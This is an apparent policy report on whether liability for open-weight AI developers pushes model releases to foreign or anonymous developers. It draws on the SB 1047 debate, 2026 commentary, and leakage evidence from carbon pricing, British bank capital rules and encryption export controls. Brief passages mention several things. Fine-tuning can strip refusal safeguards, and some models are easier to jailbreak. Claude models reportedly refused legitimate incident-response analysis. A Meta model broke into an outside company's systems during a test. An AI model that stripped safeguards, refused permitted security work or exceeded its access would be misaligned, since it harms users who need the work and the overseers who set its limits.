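# How liability for domestic open-weight AI developers can shift releases to foreign and anonymous ones

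## The argument and the terms it uses

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama models and the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed, meaning that users send requests to a company's servers and never hold the weights. Legislators have considered making developers pay when people do serious harm with their models, but courts can enforce such a rule only against developers they can find and sue. Critics answer that those developers would stop publishing weights, that users would turn to foreign laboratories, relocated firms or anonymous uploaders, and that the world would be no safer. Activity that a rule pushes beyond its reach is called leakage, a term borrowed from climate policy.

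### What a developer gives up on release

Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) only requires a model's weights to be widely available for it to count as open. The developer may keep the training data and code private and attach a licence that forbids certain uses, though a licence does little to stop someone who intends to break it.

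A release is also permanent. The developer can take down its download page and ask other sites to do the same, but existing copies remain, and their holders can share them over peer-to-peer networks. The developer receives no data when someone runs the model on a personal computer or a rented server. Specialised hosting companies know which models their customers use, and a developer could arrange some monitoring with them, but a user who wants to avoid it can run the model elsewhere.

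Built-in safeguards do not last long after this loss of control. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on new data, can remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests at low cost. The Centre for Future Generations reports thousands of "uncensored" variants of advanced models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the same loss of control and asks which chokepoints remain. The loss of control matters for liability because a developer can do little to prevent harm after it publishes the weights.

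### Liability, with and without fault

Liability makes a party pay for harm it has caused or failed to prevent. It compensates victims and also deters harm, because a developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to take precautions or drop the activity. Under fault-based liability, the developer pays only if it took too little care. California's general negligence rule is fault-based. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a 2024 AI bill, the rule makes liability depend on a "want of ordinary care". Under strict liability, the developer pays however careful it was.

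The choice between fault and strict liability matters more to open developers than to closed ones. Under a fault standard, a developer that tests its model properly can publish it and owe nothing when a stranger misuses it. Under strict liability, the developer pays for misuse it can neither see nor stop, and the sure way to avoid paying is to keep the weights private. The two standards differ less in practice, because nobody yet knows what a court would accept as proper care for a model that strangers can alter. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that liability for downstream harm would hurt open developers disproportionately even under a statute that treats all developers alike, because users can modify open models to produce illegal content.

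### Reach, substitutes, leakage and marginal risk

A reachable developer is one that can be identified, taken to court and made to pay. A substitute is another model good enough for a particular use or misuse, so a model may be a substitute for writing fraudulent emails but not for finding flaws in a power company's software. Leakage is the increase in harmful activity outside a rule's reach that the rule itself causes, which excludes any increase in misuse of Chinese models, even a doubling, that would have happened without the rule.

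Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools. A 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues centres on this idea and sets out six steps for assessing it. An analyst identifies the threat, establishes how much of that risk exists without open models, lists existing defences, presents evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily new defences could cope, and states the assumptions made. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary analyses, open models added little to automated searches for software vulnerabilities. They added much more to the making of fake sexual images, because users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop. The finding on vulnerabilities applies to the models of early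 2024 and is a poor guide to those of 2026.

Leakage and marginal risk rest on much the same comparison. If an attacker can do equal damage with a foreign model, publishing the domestic one adds little risk, and a rule that keeps it private removes little. But an assessment of marginal risk usually takes the other available models as given, whereas leakage includes any model that a foreign developer publishes because the domestic one is missing. Kapoor and colleagues also state that their framework leaves out the opportunity cost of not releasing a model, and much of the leakage argument concerns that cost.

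### Four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Release: liability leads reachable developers to publish fewer open-weight models, or weaker ones.
2. Demand: the people who would have used those models still want open ones.
3. Supply: developers outside the rule's reach provide them.
4. Hazard: the substitutes are at least as dangerous as the models they replace.

The conclusion is that global risk does not fall. This follows only if the demand and supply premises hold almost completely. If a third of would-be misusers give up, or settle for a closed model that refuses to help them, risk falls even if the substitutes are as dangerous as the originals.

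Testing the premise that liability reduces domestic releases requires comparing what developers published before and after a liability rule took effect with what developers not covered by the rule published over the same period. A decline in releases would prove little by itself, because companies have other reasons to keep weights private. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, an October 2026 issue brief from the Manhattan Institute, reports that leading laboratories withhold even their older models partly because they fear distillation, the training of a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

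The useful evidence about demand is what users do when an open model becomes unavailable or a closed one fails them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes one such case. In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion into its systems and first tried closed Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like carrying one out. The company then switched to a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai. Attackers may be more or less willing to switch than this legitimate user was. Only records of actual misuse that show which models the culprits used, and what they had tried before, would settle that.

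Chinese laboratories' current supply of open-weight models is easy to document, and the Manhattan Institute calls these laboratories the global default for open weights. It is harder to tell whether they would keep publishing, or publish more, if American releases stopped. The evidence on that is in the laboratories' finances and the Chinese government's policy.

Testing the hazard premise requires giving the domestic model and its substitute the same harmful tasks. The Manhattan brief cites independent testing that found Chinese models far easier to jailbreak, meaning to get past their safeguards with prompts, than American ones. This difference matters when the misuser is casual or when an outsider hijacks someone else's AI agent, but much less when the attacker is determined, because such an attacker would remove the safeguards from either model and cares mainly about which is more capable.

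### The dispute over SB 1047

These claims became part of the debate over a specific bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, test for dangerous capabilities before release, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill forbade release where there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from biological or chemical weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The Attorney General could sue for damages and for a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing,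 about the smallest the bill covered, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The bill based liability for releases on fault. Developers owed "reasonable care", and the quality of their safety protocol counted as evidence of whether they had taken it. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) nonetheless told the governor that the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability". That description fits the bill's unconditional duties, such as the annual audit, better than its test for releases.

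Three of the bill's provisions were especially relevant to open weights. The duty to be able to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled. Anyone who spent more than $10 million and used a set amount of computing to fine-tune a model became its responsible developer. Removing safeguards costs far less than that, so the original developer still had to take reasonable care over cheaply altered copies. The bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a kind of marginal-risk test. But under the bill's wording, "elsewhere" did not include other models above the size threshold, whatever country they came from, so a developer could not have defended itself by pointing to an equally large Chinese model that gave the same answers.

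In a commentary for the business magazine Fortune on 6 August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) objected that the bill held the original developer liable for other people's misuse, and predicted that developers would "pull back and act defensively". Li also warned that a mandatory "kill switch" would make programmers afraid to build on open models, and that universities would lose access to models they study and teach with. The text that the legislature passed answers much of the objection to the switch by limiting the requirement to copies the developer controls, although the law firm analysis Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* found it unclear what counts as "control" once weights are public. Two days after Li's article, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener with their own worries about harm to the open-source community.

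Representative Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the "natural response" to liability for downstream misuse would be to stop releasing open-source models. She also warned that companies might incorporate in other jurisdictions or withhold products from California, citing as a precedent Meta's decision that summer not to release an advanced model in Europe. The full leakage argument, which neither this letter nor Li's article contains, appears in a letter of 19 August from Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) to the Speaker of the State Assembly. They wrote that people could publish capable modified models in another state and Californians could download them, so the bill would have "minimal effect" on malicious actors trying to build weapons.

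The claim that liability would stop open releases is separate from the claim that it would move them elsewhere, and each needs its own evidence. A developer that stops publishing a model may still sell access to it through its own servers, where it can monitor use and refuse requests. Lofgren and Eshoo expected the bill to push developers towards closed development. If that were the only effect, open-source researchers would lose a great deal and misuse might well fall. The leakage argument holds only if someone outside the law's reach publishes a comparable model or has already done so. Meta's European decision is some evidence that rules make companies hold products back, but not that others release comparable products in their place.

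The bill's supporters replied mainly to the threat of relocation. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called it a "tired argument" because the bill would bind any company offering services to Californians, wherever its headquarters. Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*, made the same point for Encode Justice, a co-sponsor, and added that no sensible company would abandon the world's fifth-largest economy over a modest compliance cost. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener answered concerns about open source by pointing to the $10 million fine-tuning threshold and the amendments on control. The reply about relocation is a good one for companies with customers in the state, but it does not apply to the person Lofgren and Eshoo had in mind, who posts a file from somewhere else and sells nothing.

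Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that a rule for only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised ones became as dangerous or more so. He did not mention open weights or leakage. Because of the veto, nobody observed how developers would have responded to the bill becoming law.

### The argument in 2026

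By 2026 the competitor in the argument was China. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, an essay of 24 September, Hedlin (2026) accepts that users can strip an open model's safeguards and that no developer can recall it, but argues that American withdrawal from open models would make matters worse. Hedlin writes that most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese and only months behind the best closed ones. In Hedlin's view, closed American models cannot displace them, because open models are often cheaper and let companies keep private data on their own systems. Hedlin also warns that China might spread more dangerous models everywhere, and wants the US government to pay tens of billions of dollars for American open models that meet set standards of performance and safety.

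The essay adds a claim missing from the 2024 letters, that American releases actively lower risk by drawing users away from worse models and spreading better safeguards. To show that the United States could do this, Hedlin cites its estimated 75 per cent share of the world's computing capacity and a count of 59 significant models in a year against China's 35. Both figures concern capacity, and neither shows whether people who now choose Qwen or Kimi would switch, or whether safeguards that resist removal can be built. Hedlin is also arguing against a ban or a general retreat, so the reasoning applies to liability only to the extent that liability has the same effect, which is what the release premise claims. Brookings makes that claim when it warns that domestic rules penalising open weights would cede leadership in open models to other countries, though losing leadership is more directly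 a commercial and political problem than a safety one.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, had argued the opposite case in August. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agrees that banning open models as a class is a terrible idea but argues that they should still be subject to the duties placed on closed ones. Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after its closed predecessor had broken into an outside company's systems during a test, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing the open version less rigorously. He answers the objection that users will strip the safeguards anyway by arguing that people can also defeat those of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. The parallel is loose, since a closed developer can still cut off a customer it catches. *Beyond the Binary* (2026),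 a February report, takes a middle position by proposing to tie the degree of openness to demonstrated safety, with wider release for models that pass and restricted access where there is a credible threat of misuse.

MacCarthy's answer on enforcement addresses the supply premise. Most people get open models from Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law reaches all of these. A ban on models that fail their safety review would push them onto illicit markets, like those for stolen credit cards and illegal weapons, which ordinary businesses do not use. The ban would plausibly deter ordinary businesses, and perhaps casual misusers too, but it would hardly hinder a state-backed group or a skilled criminal. MacCarthy concedes that offshore facilities and customers remain a real gap, and suggests closing it through cooperation with China, with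 access to the American market as leverage.

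## How climate policy defines and measures leakage

The debate over SB 1047 was about whether activity would move beyond the law's reach, and it hardly covered how much would move. Climate economists have estimated the size of a similar shift since the early 1990s. When some countries restrict carbon dioxide emissions and others do not, part of what the regulated countries cut can reappear elsewhere. The economists' method for estimating this shift applies better to AI models than their figures do.

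### The leakage rate

The leakage rate is the increase in emissions outside the regulated countries divided by the reduction inside them. Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, write it in a form equivalent to

L = ΔE(outside) / −ΔE(inside)

Each ΔE is the difference between emissions with the policy and emissions in the same year without it. The minus sign turns the domestic reduction into a positive number.

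Suppose a group of countries would emit 1,000 million tonnes in 2030 without a carbon price and 900 million with one. The rest of the world would emit 3,000 million tonnes without the policy and 3,014 million with it. The leakage rate (L) is 14/100, or 14 per cent, so world emissions fall by 86 million tonnes instead of 100 million. The global reduction equals the group's reduction multiplied by (1 − L). If L is 100 per cent, the policy does not reduce world emissions, and if L is higher, the policy increases them.

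The main difficulty in measuring leakage is that it requires comparing actual emissions with what they would have been without the policy. Suppose the rest of the world emitted 2,900 million tonnes in 2025 and its emissions rose by 114 million over the next five years. If they would have reached 3,000 million without the policy, only 14 million tonnes of the rise are leakage. Nobody can observe the 3,000 million, so every estimate depends on a simulation or a comparison group.

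The leakage rate also doesn't measure how many tonnes of emissions move abroad. A stricter target pushes more tonnes abroad, but it also increases the domestic reduction, so the ratio can rise or fall. Branger and Quirion cite two simulations in which Europe cuts its emissions by 10, 20 and then 30 per cent. The leakage rate rises from 15 to 21 per cent in one and falls from 32 to 27 per cent in the other.

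### How a cut in one place raises emissions in another

The best-known channel is production moving abroad. A carbon price makes steel more expensive to produce in the regulated country, so existing steelworks there lose orders to foreign ones, and over the following years companies build new plants abroad. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, call this the competitiveness channel and treat relocation of investment as its long-run form. The amount of leakage depends on how readily buyers accept foreign steel, what it costs to ship, and how much carbon foreign plants emit per tonne.

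Emissions can also rise abroad through fuel prices, even if no factory moves. When the regulated countries burn less coal, oil and gas, world prices fall and other countries can afford to burn more. If fuel producers respond by extracting less, little extra fuel is left for others to buy, but if they keep extracting, the price falls until someone buys it. Böhringer and Rosendahl's *Understanding Carbon Leakage* shows that leakage through fuel markets shrinks as supply becomes more responsive to price, and that the fuel and competitiveness channels reinforce each other. For instance, cheaper fuel abroad lowers the costs of foreign steelworks that are already gaining orders.

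A carbon price can also reduce emissions abroad, because it gives companies a reason to develop cleaner processes that companies in unregulated countries may adopt once they are cheap. These processes take years to spread, and their spread is hard to trace to one policy. Chen and colleagues found no measurements of this effect in the observational studies they reviewed.

Foreign governments may change their own rules in response. *Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) divides a country's best response to other countries' cuts into three parts. The country has an incentive to free-ride, because the others have already reduced some of the damage. Its polluting industries have become more profitable, so restricting them now costs more. Trade also changes its income, and so how much its people will pay for a cleaner environment. This income effect can offset the other two,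 so theory alone is not enough to tell whether a unilateral cut makes other governments stricter or laxer. The OECD adds that one country's policy can also affect another's through peer learning and pressure.

Leakage can also happen within a single country. Chen and colleagues describe simulations in which a permit scheme exempts small firms and production shifts to them, although they pollute more per unit. Newsom pointed to a similar gap in SB 1047 when he objected that dangerous capabilities might appear in models below the bill's size threshold.

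### Leakage above 100 per cent and below zero

Leakage exceeds 100 per cent when emissions rise abroad by more than they fall at home. For example, a steelworks might close, cutting emissions by 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an older plant abroad emits an extra 130 tonnes to make the same steel.

Babiker (2005), in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, obtained a rate of that size in a simulation of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries only. Many earlier models had represented heavy industry as many small competitors. Babiker instead assumed a few big producers whose unit costs fall as they make more. Under that assumption, a plant that loses orders has higher costs per tonne and so loses more orders, and a modest carbon price can drive out much of an industry. Leakage reached 130 per cent under one version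 of the market structure. At that rate, the rich countries' climate policy would raise world emissions.

That figure is the top of Babiker's range, and it depends heavily on how the producers compete. None of the 25 simulation studies that Branger and Quirion collected estimated leakage above 41 per cent. However, leakage could also exceed 100 per cent without Babiker's assumptions. Chen and colleagues cite a study of American power plants that put leakage at 42 per cent when the plants switched from coal to gas. According to the study, the total could exceed 100 per cent after counting the unwanted coal that the United States exported and the additional gas that producers extracted worldwide.

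A negative rate means that the policy also reduces emissions outside its reach. *Negative Leakage* (Baylis, Fullerton and Karney, 2014) shows how this can happen without new technology. In its model, consumers buy two goods, and labour and capital can move between the industries that make them. The government slightly raises the carbon tax on one industry. Its product becomes more expensive, so consumers buy more of the other good and the other industry emits more, which is ordinary leakage. But the taxed industry also replaces carbon with clean inputs. For example, an electricity company burns less coal and spends more on engineers and wind turbines. If it draws those workers and that capital away from the untaxed industry, the untaxed industry shrinks and its emissions fall. This fall is larger than the ordinary leakage when producers can easily replace carbon and consumers are slow to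 switch products.

In a companion paper, *Leakage, Welfare, and Cost-Effectiveness of Carbon Policy*, Baylis, Fullerton and Karney (2013) showed that negative leakage in the model always comes with a loss of welfare, before counting the benefit of lower emissions. The clearest empirical example of negative leakage in the review by Chen and colleagues is from Japan, where companies under the Tokyo and Saitama permit schemes also reduced emissions at sites the schemes did not cover. The AI counterpart would be a developer that builds better safeguards because of a liability rule and then uses them in countries without such a rule, or sees foreign developers copy them.

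### What the simulations forecast

Most forecasts of leakage come from computable general equilibrium models, large systems of equations representing industries, consumers and trade across the world. The modeller solves the equations with and without the policy, then takes the difference. Branger and Quirion gathered 310 estimates from 25 studies dated 2004 to 2012, most of which used this type of model. Somewhat under half of the estimates were for policies without border adjustment, which is a charge on the carbon in imports. These estimates typically fell between 5 and 25 per cent, with a mean of 14 per cent and a full range of 2 to 41 per cent.

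The studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Fourteen of them appeared in one special issue of a journal, and nearly all the general equilibrium models used the same trade database. Branger and Quirion note that modellers compare their results with earlier ones and can adjust their settings, which may make the estimates more similar. About half of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained even after they dropped outliers and accounted for the policies and main assumptions.

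One of the more robust patterns is that leakage falls as more countries take part. Branger and Quirion's regression predicts leakage of 17 per cent if Europe acts alone and 10 per cent if the industrialised countries except Russia act together with China. The uncertainty ranges overlap a good deal, at 7 to 27 per cent and −3 to 22 per cent. Estimates also depend on how easily modellers assume buyers substitute foreign products for domestic ones. Assuming high rather than low substitution adds about 3 percentage points.

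Chen and colleagues reviewed newer and more varied studies, all of emissions trading, where a government caps emissions and companies buy and sell permits. Leakage rates in 25 simulation studies ranged from −8 to 90 per cent, with a mean of 27. General equilibrium models gave rates about 17 points lower than other models did, whereas Branger and Quirion had found them 6 points higher. The results probably differ because the other models in the newer sample often covered only electricity or a single heavy industry, where leakage is large. The average depends a good deal on which industries researchers chose to model, and Chen and colleagues warn against applying theirs to other schemes. Large simulations are also hard to interpret, even for specialists. *A Model of the Model* uses much simpler models to separate seven determinants of leakage that a full simulation combines in one result.

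### What researchers have measured

Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) describe *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* as the first evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol to use data from after it came into being. They calculated the carbon content of trade, meaning the carbon dioxide that an exporting country emits to make the goods it ships, including emissions from the electricity and materials used. Their data covered 40 countries and 12 industries from 1995 to 2007. They then used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size and the cost of trading, to test whether a Kyoto commitment changed the result.

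Countries that accepted limits may have differed from the others in ways that also affected trade, so Aichele and Felbermayr controlled separately for each country in each year. This also accounts for general trends such as China's export boom. They found that a commitment raised a country's carbon imports from uncommitted countries by about 8 per cent, and the carbon intensity of those imports by about 3 per cent. The effect was robust in at least five of the 12 industries, including basic metals and paper, but not in textiles or wood.

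The leakage rate is the rise in a country's carbon imports divided by the cut in its own emissions, so it can't be calculated from an 8 per cent rise in imports alone. If the country would otherwise have imported 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, the rise is 16 million tonnes. That is 80 per cent leakage if the country cut its own emissions by 20 million tonnes, and 10 per cent if it cut them by 160 million. In later slides, Felbermayr (2018) reports that Kyoto reduced emissions within the committed countries but left their carbon footprints, which count the emissions behind everything a country consumes, unchanged. It is safer to read this as a failure to detect a change in footprints, since there could still have been a moderate one. If footprints really did not change, leakage would be near 100 per cent.

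The European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005, gives a more direct test because researchers can see what companies had to pay. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, combined the market's administrative records with data on trade, measured in both money and embodied carbon. They tested four measures of the policy's strictness against Europe's net trade and its trade with individual partners, and found no evidence of leakage. Wang and Kuusi (2024), in *Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, used newer OECD data and found evidence of leakage, as the carbon content of Europe's imports rose while that of its exports fell.

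These results conflict less than they seem to. Aichele and Felbermayr used a Kyoto commitment as a proxy for everything a government did about emissions, and had to assume that committed countries really had stricter policies. The carbon market imposed only one cost, on certain companies, and for years the vulnerable ones got most of their permits free. Since companies barely paid this cost, it would be surprising if it had affected trade much.

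Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu of the OECD made the broadest recent estimate in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (2025). They applied a gravity model to 14 manufacturing industries in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020 and, unlike most such work, converted the results into leakage rates. The median was about 3 per cent and the mean 14 per cent, because most combinations of country and industry leak very little and a few leak a lot, especially small open economies and basic metals. Carbon taxes and permit markets increased both the volume of imports and their carbon intensity, while support for clean technology tended to make imports cleaner.

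A second OECD paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, examined steel and cement plants. Each additional dollar on the carbon price reduced a plant's emissions by 1.3 per cent on average, and a rough calculation suggested that trade offset about 13 per cent of the reduction. This is close to the mean of Branger and Quirion's simulations, but the match is partly a coincidence because only their figure includes the effect of fuel markets.

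Studies of where companies invest have found stronger evidence of leakage than studies of trade. Chen and colleagues pooled 13 estimates from three studies of international trade and could not distinguish the average effect from zero. They also pooled 25 estimates from four studies of investment and found a clear shift towards places without a carbon price. They found that this shift was larger in trade-intensive industries and in those with little capital tied up in plant. In China's regional pilot schemes, the shift appeared within about three years, at an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne. The evidence for Europe is more mixed. Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade* describes a study of confidential central bank records in which the vast majority of internationally active German companies did not increase their foreign investment because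 of the carbon market.

Companies that already own sites in several countries could presumably move emissions fastest. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, using emissions that multinationals reported by location for 2007 to 2014. According to Chen and colleagues, they found no significant movement out of Europe, although two studies of the Chinese pilots found that regulated firms passed emissions to unregulated sister companies.

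### Why forecasts and measurements differ

A simulation adds up every change in world emissions, including those caused by cheaper fuel, which Branger and Quirion describe as the dominant channel. A study of trade flows compares countries or industries that faced a policy with others that did not. A fall in the world oil price affects both groups, so the comparison largely misses its effect. A trade study could therefore find no leakage even if the simulations were right about the total.

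Modelling studies and measurements of observed leakage also cover different policies. The models in Branger and Quirion's sample most often simulated a 20 per cent cut in emissions. In practice, carbon prices were mostly low and governments protected exposed industries. Umweltbundesamt (2026), the German environment agency, gives both as reasons why observed leakage has been so limited. The measurements therefore provide little evidence about leakage at a carbon price high enough to harm those industries.

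Simulations can also underestimate leakage. Chen and colleagues point out that many assume capital stays in its own country, which rules out the investment leakage that observers have since found. Measurements are noisy too, because recessions, demand and electricity prices have so far affected trade more than carbon costs have. The evidence suggests that leakage is well below 100 per cent for most industries under the policies tried so far, but is much less certain for stricter policies.

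Electricity is a partial exception, since simulations and observations roughly agree there. A simulation of California's permit market put leakage at 45 per cent. Studies of actual generation under a similar scheme in the north-eastern United States found that utilities imported power from gas plants in neighbouring states. Electricity is the same product whoever generates it, and the transmission lines already existed.

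### Where the analogy with AI models breaks down

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so economists can subtract the tonnes added abroad from the tonnes cut at home. Uses of two AI models, however, can do different amounts of harm. If half the users of a withdrawn American model move to a weaker foreign one, leakage is 50 per cent in units of use, but harm may fall by more than half. If the foreign model is more capable or easier to jailbreak, harm may fall by less than half, or rise. A leakage rate for models therefore needs a separate measure of relative hazard. The uses that leak could also be worse than average, because a fraudster may choose a foreign model for refusing less, whereas a builder who buys foreign cement has no interest in the carbon.

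The largest channel in the carbon simulations has no good equivalent in AI either. When Europe burns less oil, the price falls and others can buy more. An American developer that keeps its weights private frees up no comparable resource, except perhaps some computing power, which it would probably use for closed models. This difference alone makes 14 per cent, or any other carbon figure, an unwise starting guess for AI.

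Industrial plants and AI models differ even more in how easily they can move. Umweltbundesamt notes that companies cannot easily relocate physical plants and that many other considerations affect where they produce. Copying a file of weights costs almost nothing, and a foreign developer that has already published a model can serve another million users without building anything. In the climate evidence, leakage is larger where movement is easier, as with electricity and industries that have little capital tied up. Carbon leakage rates therefore probably understate how many users would switch to a good foreign model that already exists. Producing a new model takes chips, data and skilled staff, which makes it more like building a steelworks, so the slow and uneven response of industrial investment may be a reasonable precedent.

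Finally, emissions add up, so a policy that cuts 100 million tonnes and leaks 14 million reduces the total by 86 million. Some misuse of AI is roughly similar, since fewer scam messages should mean fewer victims. But a group that wants help with a biological weapon needs only one sufficiently capable model, and an 86 per cent fall in total use would not stop it if it could still download that model. Conversely, if none of the available substitutes is good enough for the task, millions of ordinary users could switch to them without adding to that risk.

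## What happened when rules for banks, encryption and file sharing bound only some suppliers

Model weights are far easier to move than steelworks, so businesses that deal in money or information may be better precedents than heavy industry. Writers on those businesses call leakage regulatory arbitrage, which means changing location, legal form or supplier to avoid a rule while continuing the same activity.

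A supplier can relocate. Silent Circle, which sold encrypted communications, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014, as Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) note in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. A supplier can also stay put and change its legal form, as when a banking group books a loan through an office the local regulator does not cover. Customers can also switch to another supplier, which may have done nothing in response to the rule.

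### Bank lending in Britain

A bank's capital is mostly its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators require a minimum ratio of capital to assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Raising capital usually costs a bank more than borrowing, so a higher minimum tends to make it lend less.

From 1998 to 2007 Britain's regulator, the Financial Services Authority, set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank, ranging from 8 to 23 per cent. These minimums applied to British banks and to the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, which are separate companies. Branches of foreign banks, which are legally part of the parent bank, instead followed their home regulator's rules, usually a flat minimum of 8 per cent. A business in London could borrow from any of these lenders.

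Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used unpublished regulatory records on 104 regulated banks and 173 exempt branches. When the regulator raised a regulated bank's minimum capital requirement by one percentage point, the growth of its lending to businesses fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over the following quarters. Changes in the minimum neither followed nor preceded changes in bad loans, and the regulator's reviews concentrated on how banks organised themselves and reported. This suggests that the regulator was not just reacting to banks whose loans were going bad and which would have lent less anyway.

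To measure leakage, Aiyar and colleagues matched each branch with regulated banks that lent to the same industries, then isolated the part of those banks' change in lending that came from the capital rules. When that part fell by 1 per cent, the branch's lending rose by about 3 per cent. But the branches were much smaller. The average regulated bank lent £9.5 billion a quarter and the average branch £630 million. A 1 per cent fall across 104 banks therefore removes about £9.9 billion, and a 3 per cent rise across 173 branches adds about £3.3 billion, a leakage rate of about 33 per cent.

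Aiyar and colleagues call the estimate rough and think total leakage was probably higher, because their figure leaves out loans made from abroad and money that companies raise by selling bonds or shares. They still expected branches to be the main source of leakage, because a lender has to understand and monitor a borrower's business, which is hard to do from another country unless the borrower is very large.

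On the same figures, the exempt branches did only about a tenth of the lending, yet they replaced a third of what the rule removed. Other regulated banks did not noticeably take up the lost lending, even though they were numerous and, on average, much bigger. Aiyar and colleagues think this was because regulated banks' minimum capital requirements averaged about 11 per cent, which left the branches with a cost advantage.

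Some foreign banks had both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain. According to preliminary work that Aiyar and colleagues mention in a footnote, these banks moved loans from the subsidiary's books to the branch's when the subsidiary's minimum capital requirement rose. The same work found that this happened more than unrelated banks replacing each other's lending. This makes sense, since the bank already knew the borrower and only had to change which office made the loan.

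### American encryption controls

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and each additional bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. Before 1996 the United States controlled exports of encryption with keys longer than 40 bits under the same law as weapons, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved the controls to the Commerce Department and began to allow exports with keys of up to 56 bits if the manufacturer submitted a plan for products with a recovery feature, which lets someone other than the user get the key. Foreign companies could sell any encryption their own governments permitted.

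*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used algorithms that allow keys much longer than 56 bits. The researchers found the products by posting requests on mailing lists, searching the web and updating an older database. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, partly funded the study, and two of the researchers worked for an American security software company.

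The survey's strongest evidence concerns individual companies. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, broke into internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in browsers from Netscape or Microsoft. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half of the European market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the controls may also have cost American companies sales of other software. Baltimore Technologies, based in London and Dublin, sold a product that raised a restricted browser's encryption from 40 bits to 128, so customers could keep their American browser. Hoffman and colleagues report that the American companies PGP, RSA and Sun bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad, where they could ship products under looser rules.

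A count of products shows that substitutes existed, but not that the controls caused them. The 167 strong encryption products would have been plenty for a foreign bank that wanted to avoid American restrictions. However, internet use and online commerce were growing quickly, and foreign programmers would have written encryption software in any case. The count also depends on how hard researchers looked. Hoffman and colleagues found 149 new products in three weeks and expected they would have found many more with more time. They did not recount American products, of which the older database had listed 963, so their count cannot show whether the foreign industry was growing faster than the American one.

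A count of products also doesn't show how widely each one is used. A free program with a few dozen users counts the same as a firewall that protects most of the largest American corporations. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American software still dominated world markets although foreign products were already numerous. It also suggested that the controls had discouraged American companies from improving the security of their ordinary software. If so, the controls may have reduced the use of strong encryption around the world even while the number of foreign alternatives grew. However, the two agencies were no more neutral than the industry.

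Schneier and colleagues repeated the survey in 2016 and found 865 products, 546 of them foreign. By then the United States had relaxed its export rules, although lawyers still complained of their complexity, as in FindLaw's *Problems Remain with New Rules Liberalizing Export of Software Products*. The fall from 805 foreign products in 1999 to 546 does not establish that the controls had created the foreign industry, because neither survey claimed to be complete and few of the 1999 products appeared in the later one. Schneier and colleagues attribute the fall to the internet, which lets one product reach users everywhere. Fewer products might therefore have had many more users. For the same reasons, neither count is enough to support their statement that the 1999 survey showed that export controls had done nothing to reduce availability.

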